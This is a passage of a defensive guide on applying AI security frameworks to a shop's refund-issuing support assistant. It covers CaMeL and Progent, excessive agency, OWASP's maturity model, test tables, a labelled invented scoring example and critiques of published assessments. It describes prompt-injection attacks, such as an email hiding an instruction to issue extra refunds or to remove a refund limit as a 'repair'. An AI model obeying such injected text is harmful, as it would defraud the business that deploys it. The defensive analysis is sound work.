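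The attack on Progent was one handwritten template, whereas the filters faced a long automated search, so the gap between these results and the 90% success rates against filters doesn't show that rules are many times safer. Narisetty and colleagues make the same point, although their company, LaunchSafe, builds defences of this type. Nobody has yet published an equally strong attack on several systems that limit actions, so the case for them depends partly on their design. To get past a rule in ordinary code, an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule allows, and better wording alone isn't enough.

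CaMeL, a design by researchers including several from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted content out of planning as well as checking tool calls. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's trusted request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. Ordinary code then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. Injected text can't add a step because the plan doesn't depend on the untrusted content.

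According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it is meant to stop succeeded. Progent's loss was much larger, but CaMeL was tested with a far stronger model, so the two losses aren't comparable. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that to get reasonable results, developers had to document the format of every tool's output in advance, which is little work for two tools. They had to do this because the plan has to handle the output before any model has seen it.

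The shop's bigger problem is that a refund has to depend on what the customer wrote. A fixed plan ("look up the order in the complaint and refund it if the item arrived broken") would keep the hidden sentence from adding three more refunds. But the order number and the claim of damage still come from the email, and a fraudster can lie about both without injecting any instructions. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem for these designs is tasks in which an action has to depend on untrusted content. The usual answer is to have a person approve the action, which again relies on staff who may be misled or overloaded. Even with CaMeL, the shop would need a refund limit and its own record of approvals.

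### Whether limits on agency make a system less secure

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the emphasis on excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that a system can find and repair its own security flaws only if it has enough freedom to act, so restricting an agent can make it both less capable and less secure. He recommends giving agents more agency and directing it at the right thing.

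He accepts the principle of containing damage but fears companies will respond by adding approval steps and policy engines. Developers can review ordinary software before release because its code stays the same, but nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent produces it afresh each time. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly, finding their causes and letting the system adapt.

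ReversingLabs also interviewed two people who favour narrow permissions, though they don't answer him directly. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a login software company, argues that permissions can be fixed and predictable even when the model isn't. He says an agent's credentials should give access only to what it needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke, so that a fooled agent exposes one record instead of a whole database. Pete Pickerill of the database software company Liquibase wants something outside the model to verify the work of any agent that touches live systems.

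Maccherone is right that restrictions make agents less useful. The Slack and workspace results show that they can prevent more than half of an agent's useful work. His argument about unpredictable behaviour is weaker, because limiting an agent's effects doesn't require predicting its behaviour. The refund service can reject a £90 payment regardless of why the assistant requested it. Fast feedback also comes too late for some harms. The shop could learn from a fraudulent refund within a minute and still not get the money back.

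His case is strongest where mistakes are easy to undo. The shop could let an agent investigate failures and rewrite the assistant's code in a test copy with no access to real payments, then have a developer approve the change. The agent could make repairs freely, but it should not be able to change the refund limit, because an attacker could then inject an instruction that describes removing the limit as a repair.

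Mitigations can also restrict agents partially. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and sends only short hints to a second agent that acts. Developers can adjust the balance between security and task completion by changing how much the hints may contain. The design has no formal guarantee, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

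## Putting a framework to use

A mitigation that works in an experiment protects the online shop only after someone there has adapted, installed and checked it. Most frameworks leave much of that work to their users.

### What reviewers say about practical use

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project with contributors from companies such as Google, Amazon, Cisco and IBM, has reviewed the main frameworks to help the people who apply them. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) concludes that the frameworks are a good starting point, but that the most pressing problem is turning them into a working defence.

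CoSAI considers NIST's documents the strongest foundation for managing AI risk, but says organisations that follow them often know their risks without knowing how to reduce them. It finds that ATLAS explains attacks well but gives defenders much less help. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,000 risks, is useful for discovering risks but offers little on mitigation. OWASP's LLM list is the most practical, because a team can act on prompt injection and excessive agency straight away, but CoSAI says it doesn't fit easily into the way large companies manage overall risk.

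CoSAI attributes much of the difficulty to guidance written at different levels of detail. One document has advice as broad as "establish AI governance", while another has instructions as specific as "implement gradient masking" (a technical defence against manipulated inputs), and security teams have to improvise everything in between. The shop faces the same gap in turning "minimise the permissions of tools" into a limit of £50.

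These verdicts are plausible, but they are practitioners' opinions. CoSAI doesn't name the organisations that had trouble or explain how it learned about them. Some of its praise is also too generous. It describes OWASP's list as distilled from thousands of vulnerability reports, although the editions that existed in July 2025 relied on practitioners' judgment alone. It describes the techniques in ATLAS as observed in production, although MITRE labels some of them only as feasible.

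CoSAI divides the people who secure an AI system into five groups. It describes the groups and the frameworks separately, so the last two columns of this table are inferred from its verdicts and the frameworks' contents.

| Group in CoSAI's review | Task at the shop | Where to start | What the group still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic leadership | Decide whether the assistant may pay refunds at all | NIST AI RMF | How much loss is acceptable |
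| Implementers and engineers | Build the refund tool and its limits | OWASP's LLM and agentic lists | The exact limits |
| Operations and monitoring | Read the refund logs and respond to alerts | MITRE ATLAS | What should set off an alert |
| Compliance and governance | Answer questions from auditors, insurers and business customers | CSA AI Controls Matrix | Which records count as proof |
| Security validation and red teams | Attack a test copy of the assistant | MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's testing guides | What counts as a pass |

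One person at a small shop may belong to several groups. Even then, the developer who sets the refund limit shouldn't be the only person who tests it.

The frameworks are weakest at assigning responsibility for decisions. *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, a 2026 conference paper by Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues from the US Army Cyber Institute, examined the guidance that governance frameworks give leaders, engineers and operators. The frameworks rarely specify who accepts the remaining risk, who declares a system ready or who may suspend it. NIST's framework encourages organisations to distinguish between roles such as developer, owner and operator, but leaves organisations to assign those decisions themselves. It also doesn't specify what evidence a decision-maker should request from engineers and operators.

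Shrestha and colleagues studied documents rather than companies at work, but they cite a review of research on responsible AI governance in which only five of 61 studies addressed who does what, when and how. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that many frameworks in a collection of more than 40 named no intended audience, and others described it so generally that an organisation would struggle to assign the work. Those frameworks concern responsible AI in general, so the finding may not hold for security frameworks as a group.

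The shop can fill this gap with a one-page document. For example, the head of customer service accepts the risk of automatic refunds up to £50 after seeing the latest test results, the lead developer declares each new version ready, and any duty manager can switch off the refund tool without asking permission. Ownership is harder to assign when several companies supply parts of the system. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved in May, aims to identify who is accountable for what in such cases.

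Frameworks can also help before there is anything to test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion article, recommends comparing a proposed agent with OWASP's risks early in development. It also describes the list as a useful shared vocabulary. At the shop, the developers might spend an hour with the agentic list and decide to leave out long-term memory, which is much less work than securing it later.

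### What the adoption figures measure

Framework publishers tend to report how many people are interested. OWASP announced more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 LLM list within 48 hours and more than 30,000 members of its project on LinkedIn. Download counts don't show how many people read the 122-page document or changed any software because of it.

Surveys of companies give slightly more direct evidence of practice. In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, 42% of companies reported monitoring, 38% access control and 19% adversarial testing, and a quarter had no controls specific to AI. NeuralTrust sells AI security products, so it benefits when companies look unprepared. But if the figures are roughly right, most companies with AI controls have not tested whether those controls stop an attack.

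*Large Enterprise Requirements to Scale Agentic AI Part B* (2026), from ONUG, a forum for technology teams at large companies, reports that respondents saw tool calls as the riskiest thing agents do. They blamed slow adoption on missing runtime controls, governance and safeguards rather than the limits of the models. These responses support newer frameworks' focus on actions, but they provide little evidence about whether the frameworks help.

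None of these figures shows whether companies that use a framework lose less money or suffer fewer incidents than similar companies that don't. Even a direct comparison could mislead, because companies that adopt frameworks probably already have larger security teams. A large retailer could run a fairer test by introducing a framework in some departments first and running the same attacks on every department's assistants before and after the first group adopts it.

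### OWASP's maturity model

OWASP's June 2026 report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, includes a model for deciding whether a company's governance is good enough for the agents it runs. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the model places each use of an agent on two scales, the type of agent and the maturity of the company's governance.

The first scale has six levels.

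| Level | Type of agent | What it could be at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, which staff use without approval | An employee pastes complaints into a personal chatbot account |
| AT1 | An assistant that a vendor fully controls | The shop switches on the reply assistant in its email service |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the company's data but can't run arbitrary code | A help-desk service answers questions from the shop's order records |
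| AT3 | An agent that staff configure on a low-code platform and that acts on real data | A manager connects incoming emails to refunds through a settings menu |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code | A coding agent repairs the shop's website |
| AT5 | A custom agent built in-house | The shop's developers build the support assistant and control its account, tools and limits |

The governance scale has four levels. At Level 0, the company doesn't recognise that agents bring new risks. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects without defined limits on autonomy, and nobody is clearly accountable. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner, logs, periodic monitoring, and human involvement in high-impact decisions. At Level 3, monitoring is continuous, software enforces the policies, and staff can stop an agent with a kill switch.

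Each combination is rated green, yellow or red. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means the security and governance teams may not see everything, and red means the company has deployed the agent without adequate governance. A company with an agent in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the company's existing controls are enough.

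The support assistant is at AT5 if the shop's developers built it. Its governance level depends on more than the refund limit. Suppose the refund service enforces the £50 rule and logs every attempt, but the shop has no written AI policy and nobody owns the assistant. The enforced rule resembles part of Level 3, the logs belong to Level 2, and the missing owner belongs to Level 1. The cautious choice is Level 1, because the shop doesn't meet all of Level 2's requirements. To reach Level 2, it could write the policy, check which laws apply, name an owner and set dates for reviewing the logs. The shop should then look up its combination of AT5 and governance level in OWASP's table before it lets the assistant pay anyone.

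An agent's type is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. An in-house assistant that only drafts replies would also be at AT5, while an AT3 agent with an unlimited refund tool could lose far more money. Under the second of OWASP's two remedies, the shop's assistant would propose refunds and staff would pay them. This would sharply reduce the risk, but the assistant would still be a custom agent at AT5. The shop should therefore record the assistant's two levels together with the largest loss it could cause in a day.

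The model's other limitation is that companies can grade themselves. In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme argues that the model doesn't account for who validated a company's claimed level. The objection is sound, even though the source is only a personal blog post, and it is one argument for independent certification. The shop could partly address it by attaching evidence to each claim, such as the date a duty manager last tested the kill switch.

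Despite these weaknesses, the model suits a busy team because it leads to a decision. OWASP's Sotiropoulos said at the model's launch that new guidance imposes a "cognitive tax" on the people who have to keep reading it. He advised companies to find their most advanced agents, start with the riskiest work, and decide whether to invest in controls or restrict the agents.

### What crosswalks save and what they can't prove

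A company that already follows a general security standard can use a crosswalk to see which of its existing controls are relevant to its AI systems, rather than starting again. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. Without a crosswalk, checking every vulnerability against every framework would take 1,275 comparisons, many of them with documents hundreds of pages long.

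Crosswalks save the most work when a company can use the same evidence for several requests. If an auditor, an insurer and a business customer each ask about the refund account under a different standard, the shop can send all three the same list of permissions and test result. Crosswalks can also reveal gaps, because an entry with no match in the company's existing standard probably needs new work.

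A match is much weaker evidence than a gap, because it may mean only that two entries cover the same subject. For example, a crosswalk might map excessive agency to a general control on least privilege. An audit of who can use the refund account could satisfy that control without revealing that the assistant can refund any order for any amount.

Matches between frameworks also become unreliable when they are chained. Excessive agency might match a control on access rights, and that control might match a rule about staff passwords in another standard, but a password policy doesn't limit the refunds an agent can issue. A match applies only to the editions compared in the crosswalk, so OWASP's 2026 renumbering can make an older table misleading.

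Before relying on a match, the shop should read both entries and check whether the evidence for one would convince someone asking about the other. For the refund account, a log entry showing the service refusing a £90 payment would be convincing, but a list of authorised users would not.

### Turning excessive agency into controls and tests

The excessive agency entry is specific enough to turn into rules for the assistant. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, recommends handling authorisation in the downstream system, here the refund service, instead of letting the model decide whether an action is allowed. It also recommends complete mediation, in which that system checks every request against the security policy.

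OWASP gives the example of a tool that is meant only to read records but uses an account that can also change and delete them. This example applies to the shop's order lookup. Google's guide for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, calls for human approval of every high-impact operation, so the shop has to decide whether a £20 refund counts as high-impact.

The table shows how the shop could turn this advice into controls. The limits are examples, and the shop should base its own on its margins and past fraud losses.

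| Advice | Control at the shop | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent fewer functions | The assistant's account can use only the order lookup and the refund function | Use the account to change a delivery address | The system refuses and logs the attempt |
| Limit permissions | The order lookup can read records but can't change them | Try to change the date of an order | The record stays the same |
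| Authorise actions outside the model | The refund service rejects amounts above £50 unless the shop's own records contain a staff approval | Request £50.00 and then £50.01, with no approval for either | The service pays the first and refuses the second |
| Check every request | The service compares the order and amount with the approval when it pays | Approve £60 for one order, then request £90 for that order and £60 for another | The service refuses both |
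| Limit autonomy | Each complaint can lead to one automatic refund at most | Request the kettle refund and the three extra refunds under one complaint | The service pays no more than one |
| Limit the damage | The assistant can pay out £500 a day at most | Request 26 refunds of £20 for separate orders and complaints | The service pays 25 and holds the last |

The tester should call the shop's systems directly, using the assistant's account. If the tester only sent emails, the model might decline the £50.01 refund itself, and the test wouldn't show whether the refund limit worked.

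The refund service should also enforce one of the developer's original instructions, never to refund an order twice. The prompt gives the assistant this instruction, but the model may not always comply. A rule in ordinary code would block a second refund whether the request came from a fraudster or an honest mistake. A tester could check the rule by sending two identical refund requests at the same moment and counting the payments.

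Staff approvals need a test too, because a tired employee can undo the £50 limit with one click. The shop could mix a few invented fraudulent requests into a normal day's requests, each with a convincing summary from the assistant, and see how many the staff reject. If an employee approves one, the shop should look at the approval screen and the number of requests before blaming them.

The kettle email needs a different kind of pass mark, because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same message. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible and suggest repeating the test. They also say the attacks should fit the application's purpose. Asking the shop's assistant to write malware would be a poor test of its resistance to refund fraud.

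If an instruction hidden in an email works 5% of the time, the chance that it fails in all ten of ten separate runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the shop could easily see ten clean results from a vulnerable assistant. It would need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and it applies only to that one email. A fraudster who words the instruction better may have a much higher success rate.

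The shop can set a maximum success rate for injections over a stated number of runs, but it should accept no failures from the refund service.

### A worked selection

The shop also has to choose which frameworks to use. The published coverage scores won't settle this, because they rely on threat lists drawn up for other systems, so the shop needs a short list of its own. **All the numbers in this example are invented, and frameworks A and B are not real frameworks.**

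The shop lists ten threats and weights each from 1 to 3 by how much the shop could lose. It then reads both frameworks and counts a threat as addressed by a framework only if that framework recommends a mitigation specific enough to turn into a control.

| Threat | Weight | Addressed by |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email triggers refunds | 3 | A |
| The assistant reveals another customer's address | 2 | A |
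| The assistant's account can pay any customer | 2 | A |
| A software package contains malicious code | 2 | A |
| A flood of emails runs up the bill for the model | 1 | A |
| A reply carries malicious code onto the shop's website | 1 | A |
| The assistant gives the wrong delivery date | 1 | A |
| The assistant stores a false approval and pays again later | 3 | B |
| Staff approve a fraud because the summary is convincing | 2 | B |
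| Customers claim small refunds for goods that aren't damaged | 3 | Neither |
| **Total** | **20** | |

Framework A addresses seven of the ten threats, or 70% by count. Those seven have a combined weight of 12 out of 20, so its coverage by weight is 60%. The weighted figure is lower because A misses two of the three heaviest threats.

Framework B adds two threats with a combined weight of 5. Together, the frameworks address nine threats (90%) with a weight of 17 (85%).

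The shop should judge a second framework by what it adds to the first. If B addresses nothing else, it covers 20% of the threats by count. A third framework that addressed six of the seven threats A covers, plus the convincing summary, would score 70%, but it would add only one threat, with a weight of 2. B is the better addition to A, despite its much lower score.

The shop needs its own control for the last threat, which has a weight of 3, because a false claim for £20 requires no hidden instruction and is below the limit for staff approval. The shop could allow each customer one automatic refund every six months and ask for a returned item or a photograph after that. It can test the rule by submitting a second claim from the same customer a week after the first. Experienced customer service staff would probably think of this threat before a security specialist, so they should help write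 the list of threats.

The weights are judgments, so the shop should check whether different weights would change its decision. If it doubled the weight of false claims from 3 to 6, the total would rise to 23, and A and B together would cover 17, or 74%. A and B would still be the right pair, but the shop would have a stronger reason to build its own control first.

Coverage of 85% means that the shop has found suitable advice for most of its threats, but it may still have no protection against them. If after a month it had working, tested controls against hidden instructions, the overpowered account and false claims, the threats with such controls would have a combined weight of 8, or 40% of the total. For a manager who wants one number each month, this percentage is more useful than coverage.

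### Signs that adoption has become paperwork

A company can keep all its framework documents in order while its defences get worse. The shop should be worried if it notices any of the following:

- The risk register says that the shop has dealt with excessive agency, but nobody can find the code that enforces the refund limit.
- Policies and contracts refer to "the OWASP Top 10" without naming the list or the edition.
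- The test reports contain no failures, no dates or no record of what the tester sent.
- The person named as the assistant's owner has left the company, or can't switch off the refund tool.
- Staff approve almost every refund within a few seconds.
- The shop keeps detailed logs, but nobody has opened them since the launch.
- Coverage goes up when someone adopts another document, although the software hasn't changed.
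- A temporary increase in the refund limit has no end date.

None of these proves that the assistant is insecure. For instance, an assistant with good controls might legitimately pass every test. But a manager can check most of them in an afternoon by choosing one entry in the risk register and asking for the rule, the latest test result and the name of the person responsible. If any of the three is missing, the manager should assume that other entries have the same problem until someone has checked them.

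### When to evaluate again

Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating attack tests, especially after an application's structure changes. CoSAI adds that a model's behaviour can drift even when nobody has changed the code. The shop can't repeat the whole evaluation every week, so it should decide in advance which events require further evaluation.

| Event | What the shop should check again |
|---|---|
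| The assistant gets a new tool or wider permissions | The threat list, the weights and every test that involves the tool |
| The supplier changes the model | The repeated injection tests, and whether the assistant still handles honest complaints properly |
| The assistant gains memory, accepts images or starts working with another agent | Whether the chosen frameworks cover the new feature |
| Someone raises a refund limit or removes a cap on requests | The test for that limit, and any defence that seemed to work only because of the cap |
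| A framework's publisher releases a new edition | Changed definitions, merged entries and the crosswalks that depend on them |
| The shop suffers a fraud or narrowly avoids one | Whether the threat was on the list, and whether its weight was too low |
| A new law, contract or insurance policy applies | Which evidence the shop now has to provide |
| The owner leaves or the team changes | Who accepts the risk and who can switch the assistant off |

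The second event is easy to miss, because a supplier can update a model without the shop releasing any new software. The shop should ask its supplier for notice of such changes, or run a few of its injection tests every week to spot any difference itself.

A new edition may need less work than it seems, because the refund service needs its limit no matter where OWASP ranks excessive agency. The shop should pay more attention to changes in the advice, such as OWASP's demotion of filters in 2026, because they could show that it relies too heavily on one defence. It should also set a date for a full review, perhaps once a year, in case none of these events occurs or nobody notices when one does.

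## How far outside assessments can be trusted

Few teams have time to run every check on a framework themselves, so the online shop will rely partly on other people's assessments. These may come from academic papers, vendors' blog posts or documents that promote a rival framework. Many are useful, but the shop has to check them too.

### Authors with a framework of their own

People who criticise existing frameworks often have a new one to offer. Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP's lists and guidelines from AI companies. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts Microsoft's older threat classification to AI systems. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) turns ATLAS into rules for calculating how feasible each attack technique is. (This Huang is not the author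 of MAESTRO.) Each of the three works has a comparison table in which its own framework comes out best.

| Work | What the table compares | The authors' own entry | What the table leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Content safety, AI security, life cycle, agents and tools, multiple media, supply chain, unified integration | "Yes" seven times | Mitigations |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Primary focus, key limitation, use within STRIDE-AI | A dash under "Key Limitation" | STRIDE-AI's own limitations |
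| Huang and colleagues | Evidence, controls, executable rules, output, attack detail, traceability, breadth, dependence on the assessor | "Yes" five times; "Low" dependence on the assessor | Whether the results match what attackers can do |

Five of the seven rows in Cisco's comparison table restate Cisco's own design principles, such as covering several media and combining security with content safety. The table therefore mainly shows whether other publishers shared Cisco's aims. Only three of the 28 ratings for the alternatives are "Yes". A row for mitigations would have been less flattering to Cisco. The first release of Chang and colleagues' catalogue doesn't match every attack to controls, although they object that OWASP's lists are hard to turn into controls.

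Some of Cisco's ratings are also too harsh. OWASP gets "No" for multiple media, although its 2025 entry on prompt injection discussed instructions hidden in images. It also gets "No" for content safety, although Chang and colleagues describe its coverage as "limited" in their appendix. ATLAS gets "No" for agents and tools, although MITRE had reportedly added 14 techniques for agents two months earlier.

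In their table, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give "LLMs only" as the key limitation of OWASP's list but enter a dash for STRIDE-AI. Later in the paper, they acknowledge two limitations that could have gone there: STRIDE-AI is itself "currently optimized for LLMs", and its risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgment.

The evidence for STRIDE-AI comes from a test close to the shop's situation, on a chatbot that read customers' emails. The researchers ran 50 attack prompts three times each, before and after adding two defences. One stripped markup from retrieved documents, and the other put labels around the emails. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The figures for each type of attack can't all be exact, because each type had 30 runs and the 85% reported for role-play attacks would mean 25.5 successes. More importantly, the test measures the two defences rather than the framework.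 Nobody assessed the same chatbot with OWASP's list, which already ranked prompt injection first, so the test can't show that STRIDE-AI finds anything the list would miss.

Huang and colleagues have a better claim to consistency because their calculation always gives the same result for the same scores, and they have proved that strengthening a control can never make an attack look more feasible. But a person still has to inspect the evidence and score each control from 0 to 3. Two assessors could score the shop's refund limit differently and get different results, so rating dependence on the assessor as "Low" understates it.

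One experiment raised selected scores to the maximum, which lowered an overall index of feasibility and impact from 324 to 266 for one project and from 198 to 184 for another. The accompanying proof rules out any rise in the index from this change. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation responds as designed. Showing that the projects became safer would require testing them with real attacks.

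The result of a comparison depends as much on which frameworks are included as on which criteria are used. Huang and colleagues compare their framework with a Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) document on model risk management, which their table marks "No" on whether it has a layer of controls. The table doesn't include the CSA's AI Controls Matrix.

An author with a stake in the outcome may still be right. People who build a framework have to read the existing ones closely, and they may be building theirs because they found a real gap. All three groups say that NIST's AI RMF lacks detailed instructions. Dhiman agrees, and a reader can confirm this by looking in the RMF for a specific limit or test. Academics who sell nothing also have a stake, because they have to show that their work fills a gap. An evaluator should check individual criticisms against the framework's text and give little weight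 to the overall score, because the author chose what to score.

### Mistakes in commentary on OWASP's 2026 list

Other reviewers have no rival framework but get the facts wrong. Several say that excessive agency made the biggest move on OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks. Invicti calls it the "biggest climb", and Superblocks (2026) makes the same claim in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. So does whyaiman in *OWASP Top 10 LLM Security Risks 2026*, which reports in the next item that unbounded consumption climbed four places. Excessive agency rose only three, and the biggest move in either direction was improper output handling's fall of five. Excessive agency's rise into the top three may well matter more to readers than these larger moves.

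An August 2026 note from the CSA, written with AI assistance, says that sensitive information disclosure kept its place for a third year. It was second in 2025 and 2026, but sixth in 2023. Prompt injection is the only risk that has kept the same place in all three editions, so the CSA may have confused it with sensitive information disclosure. The note also quotes ReversingLabs as calling excessive agency's rise the "biggest move in the ranking". A later copy of the ReversingLabs article doesn't contain those words, though ReversingLabs may have edited the article.

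AI assistance is not the only source of such errors. ReversingLabs presents a warning by Advait Patel as being about embedding weaknesses, but his quoted words are about output handling. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts unbounded consumption tenth and misinformation eighth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* correctly puts them sixth and seventh.

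Some statements are too vague to be right or wrong. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a post for the security company Akamai, Meiri (2026) says that hidden context exposure has "risen in prominence". Its rank fell from seventh to eighth, but OWASP widened the entry, and Meiri may be referring to that change.

Most of these mistakes would not change what the shop does, but two in Superblocks' article could. Superblocks, which sells a platform for building internal software, advises testing for prompt injection and information disclosure first because they have the highest incidence "by a wide margin". In OWASP's own analysis, prompt injection ranked only 12th by incidents. Superblocks also says that incident data moved unbounded consumption up the list, but the vote alone determined its place. Testing for prompt injection first is still sensible for the shop, but a manager who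 believed these two claims would think the ranking rests on much stronger evidence than it does.

Repetition doesn't make a claim more reliable when commentators copy from one another. The CSA's note, for example, cites Cyber Security News. An evaluator can check most claims about ranks in a few minutes by comparing OWASP's two latest lists, whereas another commentary might only repeat the same mistake.

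### Criticism that ignores a framework's purpose

A criticism of a framework can be accurate and still be a weak reason to reject it. Huang and colleagues give the AI RMF a "No" for assessing specific attacks, and Chang and colleagues say it lacks the detail security staff need for everyday threat modelling. Both are right about its contents, but the AI RMF is a process for managing risk, and a company that follows it should end up consulting an attack catalogue. NIST publishes its taxonomy of attacks separately, which makes sense because attack techniques change much faster than the need for someone to be responsible for them.

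A stronger objection would concern something the framework is meant to do. For example, Shrestha and colleagues found it unclear who accepts the remaining risk, and adding more attack techniques wouldn't fix that.

The missing techniques matter if somebody presents the AI RMF as sufficient by itself. If a supplier told the shop that following the framework had made an assistant resistant to prompt injection, the fault would lie in that claim, and the shop should ask for attack tests.

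### Assessments that a new edition has overtaken

In April 2026, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an anonymous online guide, described the 2025 edition as current and said that OWASP had announced no date for an update. That edition remained current only until August. The guide also lists excessive agency as new in 2025, although it was already in the 2023 list. A guide from the security company CrowdStrike advertises the company's 2026 threat report but explains version 1.1 of OWASP's list, from 2023.

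OWASP's renumbering can also mislead buyers. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 list but means misinformation in the 2026 list, so a buyer using the newer list would misread a 2025 review that praised a product's handling of LLM07. Criticisms of the list can become outdated too. For example, the complaint that the 2025 entry on system prompts ignored the descriptions of an assistant's tools no longer applies, because the entry on hidden context exposure now includes them.

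Some findings in an old assessment remain useful. If a tester showed that a particular filter misses reworded attacks, OWASP's renumbering doesn't change that result, though an update to the filter might. An evaluator should look up what the publisher changed and keep only the findings about unchanged text or software.

### What a reader of the document can't see

A review of a framework's text can establish what it recommends and whether the advice is clear, but not what companies do with the advice. Two shops might read OWASP's entry on excessive agency and both decide on a £50 refund limit. One builds the limit into its refund service, while the other only writes it in the assistant's prompt. Both could truthfully say they had used OWASP's list, but only the first has a limit that the model can't exceed.

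Breach records alone also can't show whether a framework works. A shop that follows advice to log and review refunds will discover fraud it used to miss, so its recorded incidents may rise after it adopts a framework even if its actual losses fall. A company that keeps no logs could report no incidents for a year because it failed to detect them.

Huang and colleagues say that their framework does not predict incident rates. Reviewers who conclude from a document alone that a framework "reduces breaches" are guessing.

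### The argument for independent certification

Some people want independent bodies to check the systems themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes responsible AI, which is about a company's internal process, from trustworthy AI, which is about real-world results that outsiders can verify. It argues that buyers can't tell the two apart. Any company can claim to be careful, so buyers discount every such claim, and a company that spends money on safety gets little in return. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on markets in which buyers can't judge quality.

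Publishing more information would not necessarily solve the problem. Companies have a reason to say little, because documenting a system's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to people who might sue. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. They propose a tiered certificate from an independent body that examines the deployed system and requires evidence of benefit as well as safety.

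They rate ten instruments as "Strong", "Partial" or "None" to show that nothing like this exists. They describe eight dimensions, but the table has only seven. Six of the ten get "None" for market signalling, which means giving buyers a sign of quality they can use. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, gets "Strong".

One of the six is ISO/IEC 42001, and its rating is hard to accept because companies can show customers a certificate from an accredited body. The paper itself notes that SOC 2, an audit standard for companies that handle customers' data, spread because business customers began to demand it. An ISO certificate could influence buyers in the same way.

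The selection is also narrow for anyone interested in security. It includes the AI RMF but not the OWASP lists, ATLAS or the AI Controls Matrix. It omits two certification schemes that the shop might encounter, the CSA's STAR for AI and AIUC-1 for agents. The conclusion that no instrument combines all the desired features therefore applies only to the ten the authors chose. They also chose the desired features, which describe their own proposal. Their table has no row for that proposal, so readers can't compare it with the existing schemes on cost or results.

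The Digital Trust Council published the paper, and one of the 17 authors lists the Council as her affiliation. The authors say they don't endorse a specific scheme, and they want certifiers to disclose conflicts of interest. Readers should still find out whether the Council plans to run or approve certificates, because it would then benefit from the demand the paper is meant to create.

Certification could add independent testing, which a framework can't provide. An outsider could send the kettle email to the shop's assistant, try to pay £50.01 without approval, and tell business customers the result. The shop would have a reason to fix problems before the test, and customers could compare it with other certified shops. This works only if a careless company can't easily get the same certificate. If a certifier accepted written policies as proof, careless companies could be certified too,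 and the market would still be full of insecure products.

One objection to certification is that it would need too much new evidence. The paper's reply is that leading AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records. That is a weak answer for the shop, which buys its model from such a developer. Under the paper's proposal, certifiers should examine deployed systems rather than models, and the developer's records won't show whether the shop's refund service has a limit. Small companies would have to produce much of this evidence from scratch.

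Partial credit is another difficulty. The paper praises LEED, a certificate for green buildings, because a building can qualify without a perfect score on any one criterion. That suits energy and water use, where a good result in one can reasonably offset a poor result in the other. But a fraudster needs only one way in, so excellent logs and a clear policy don't make up for a tool that can issue unlimited refunds. The paper does call for a minimum level of risk control, which would have to be strict for security.

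Certification alone would not show that the underlying framework reduces harm. The spread of SOC 2 shows that buyers can make a certificate common, but not that certified companies suffer fewer breaches. A certificate also describes a system at the time of the assessment, and the shop might give its assistant a new tool a week later.

### Questions to ask of any assessment

1. Who wrote the assessment, and do they offer a rival framework, a product or a certificate?
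2. Which edition did they assess, and what has the publisher changed since?
3. Does the main criticism concern something that the framework is meant to do?
4. Who chose the criteria and the frameworks to compare, and what did they leave out?
5. Is the claim that matters most to your decision true when you check it in the framework itself?
6. Did the authors read a document, observe companies that use it, or attack real systems?
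7. Could any result have counted against the authors' own proposal?

The shop should look for another assessment if the authors don't identify the edition or if their central claim fails the check. If the authors merely have an interest in the result, the shop should check more of their claims.

### How to measure a framework's effect

A study of whether a framework improves security would have to compare similar companies with and without it, then attack their systems. It could work as follows:

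1. Researchers recruit companies with similar agents, such as support assistants that can issue refunds, and choose one edition of one framework.
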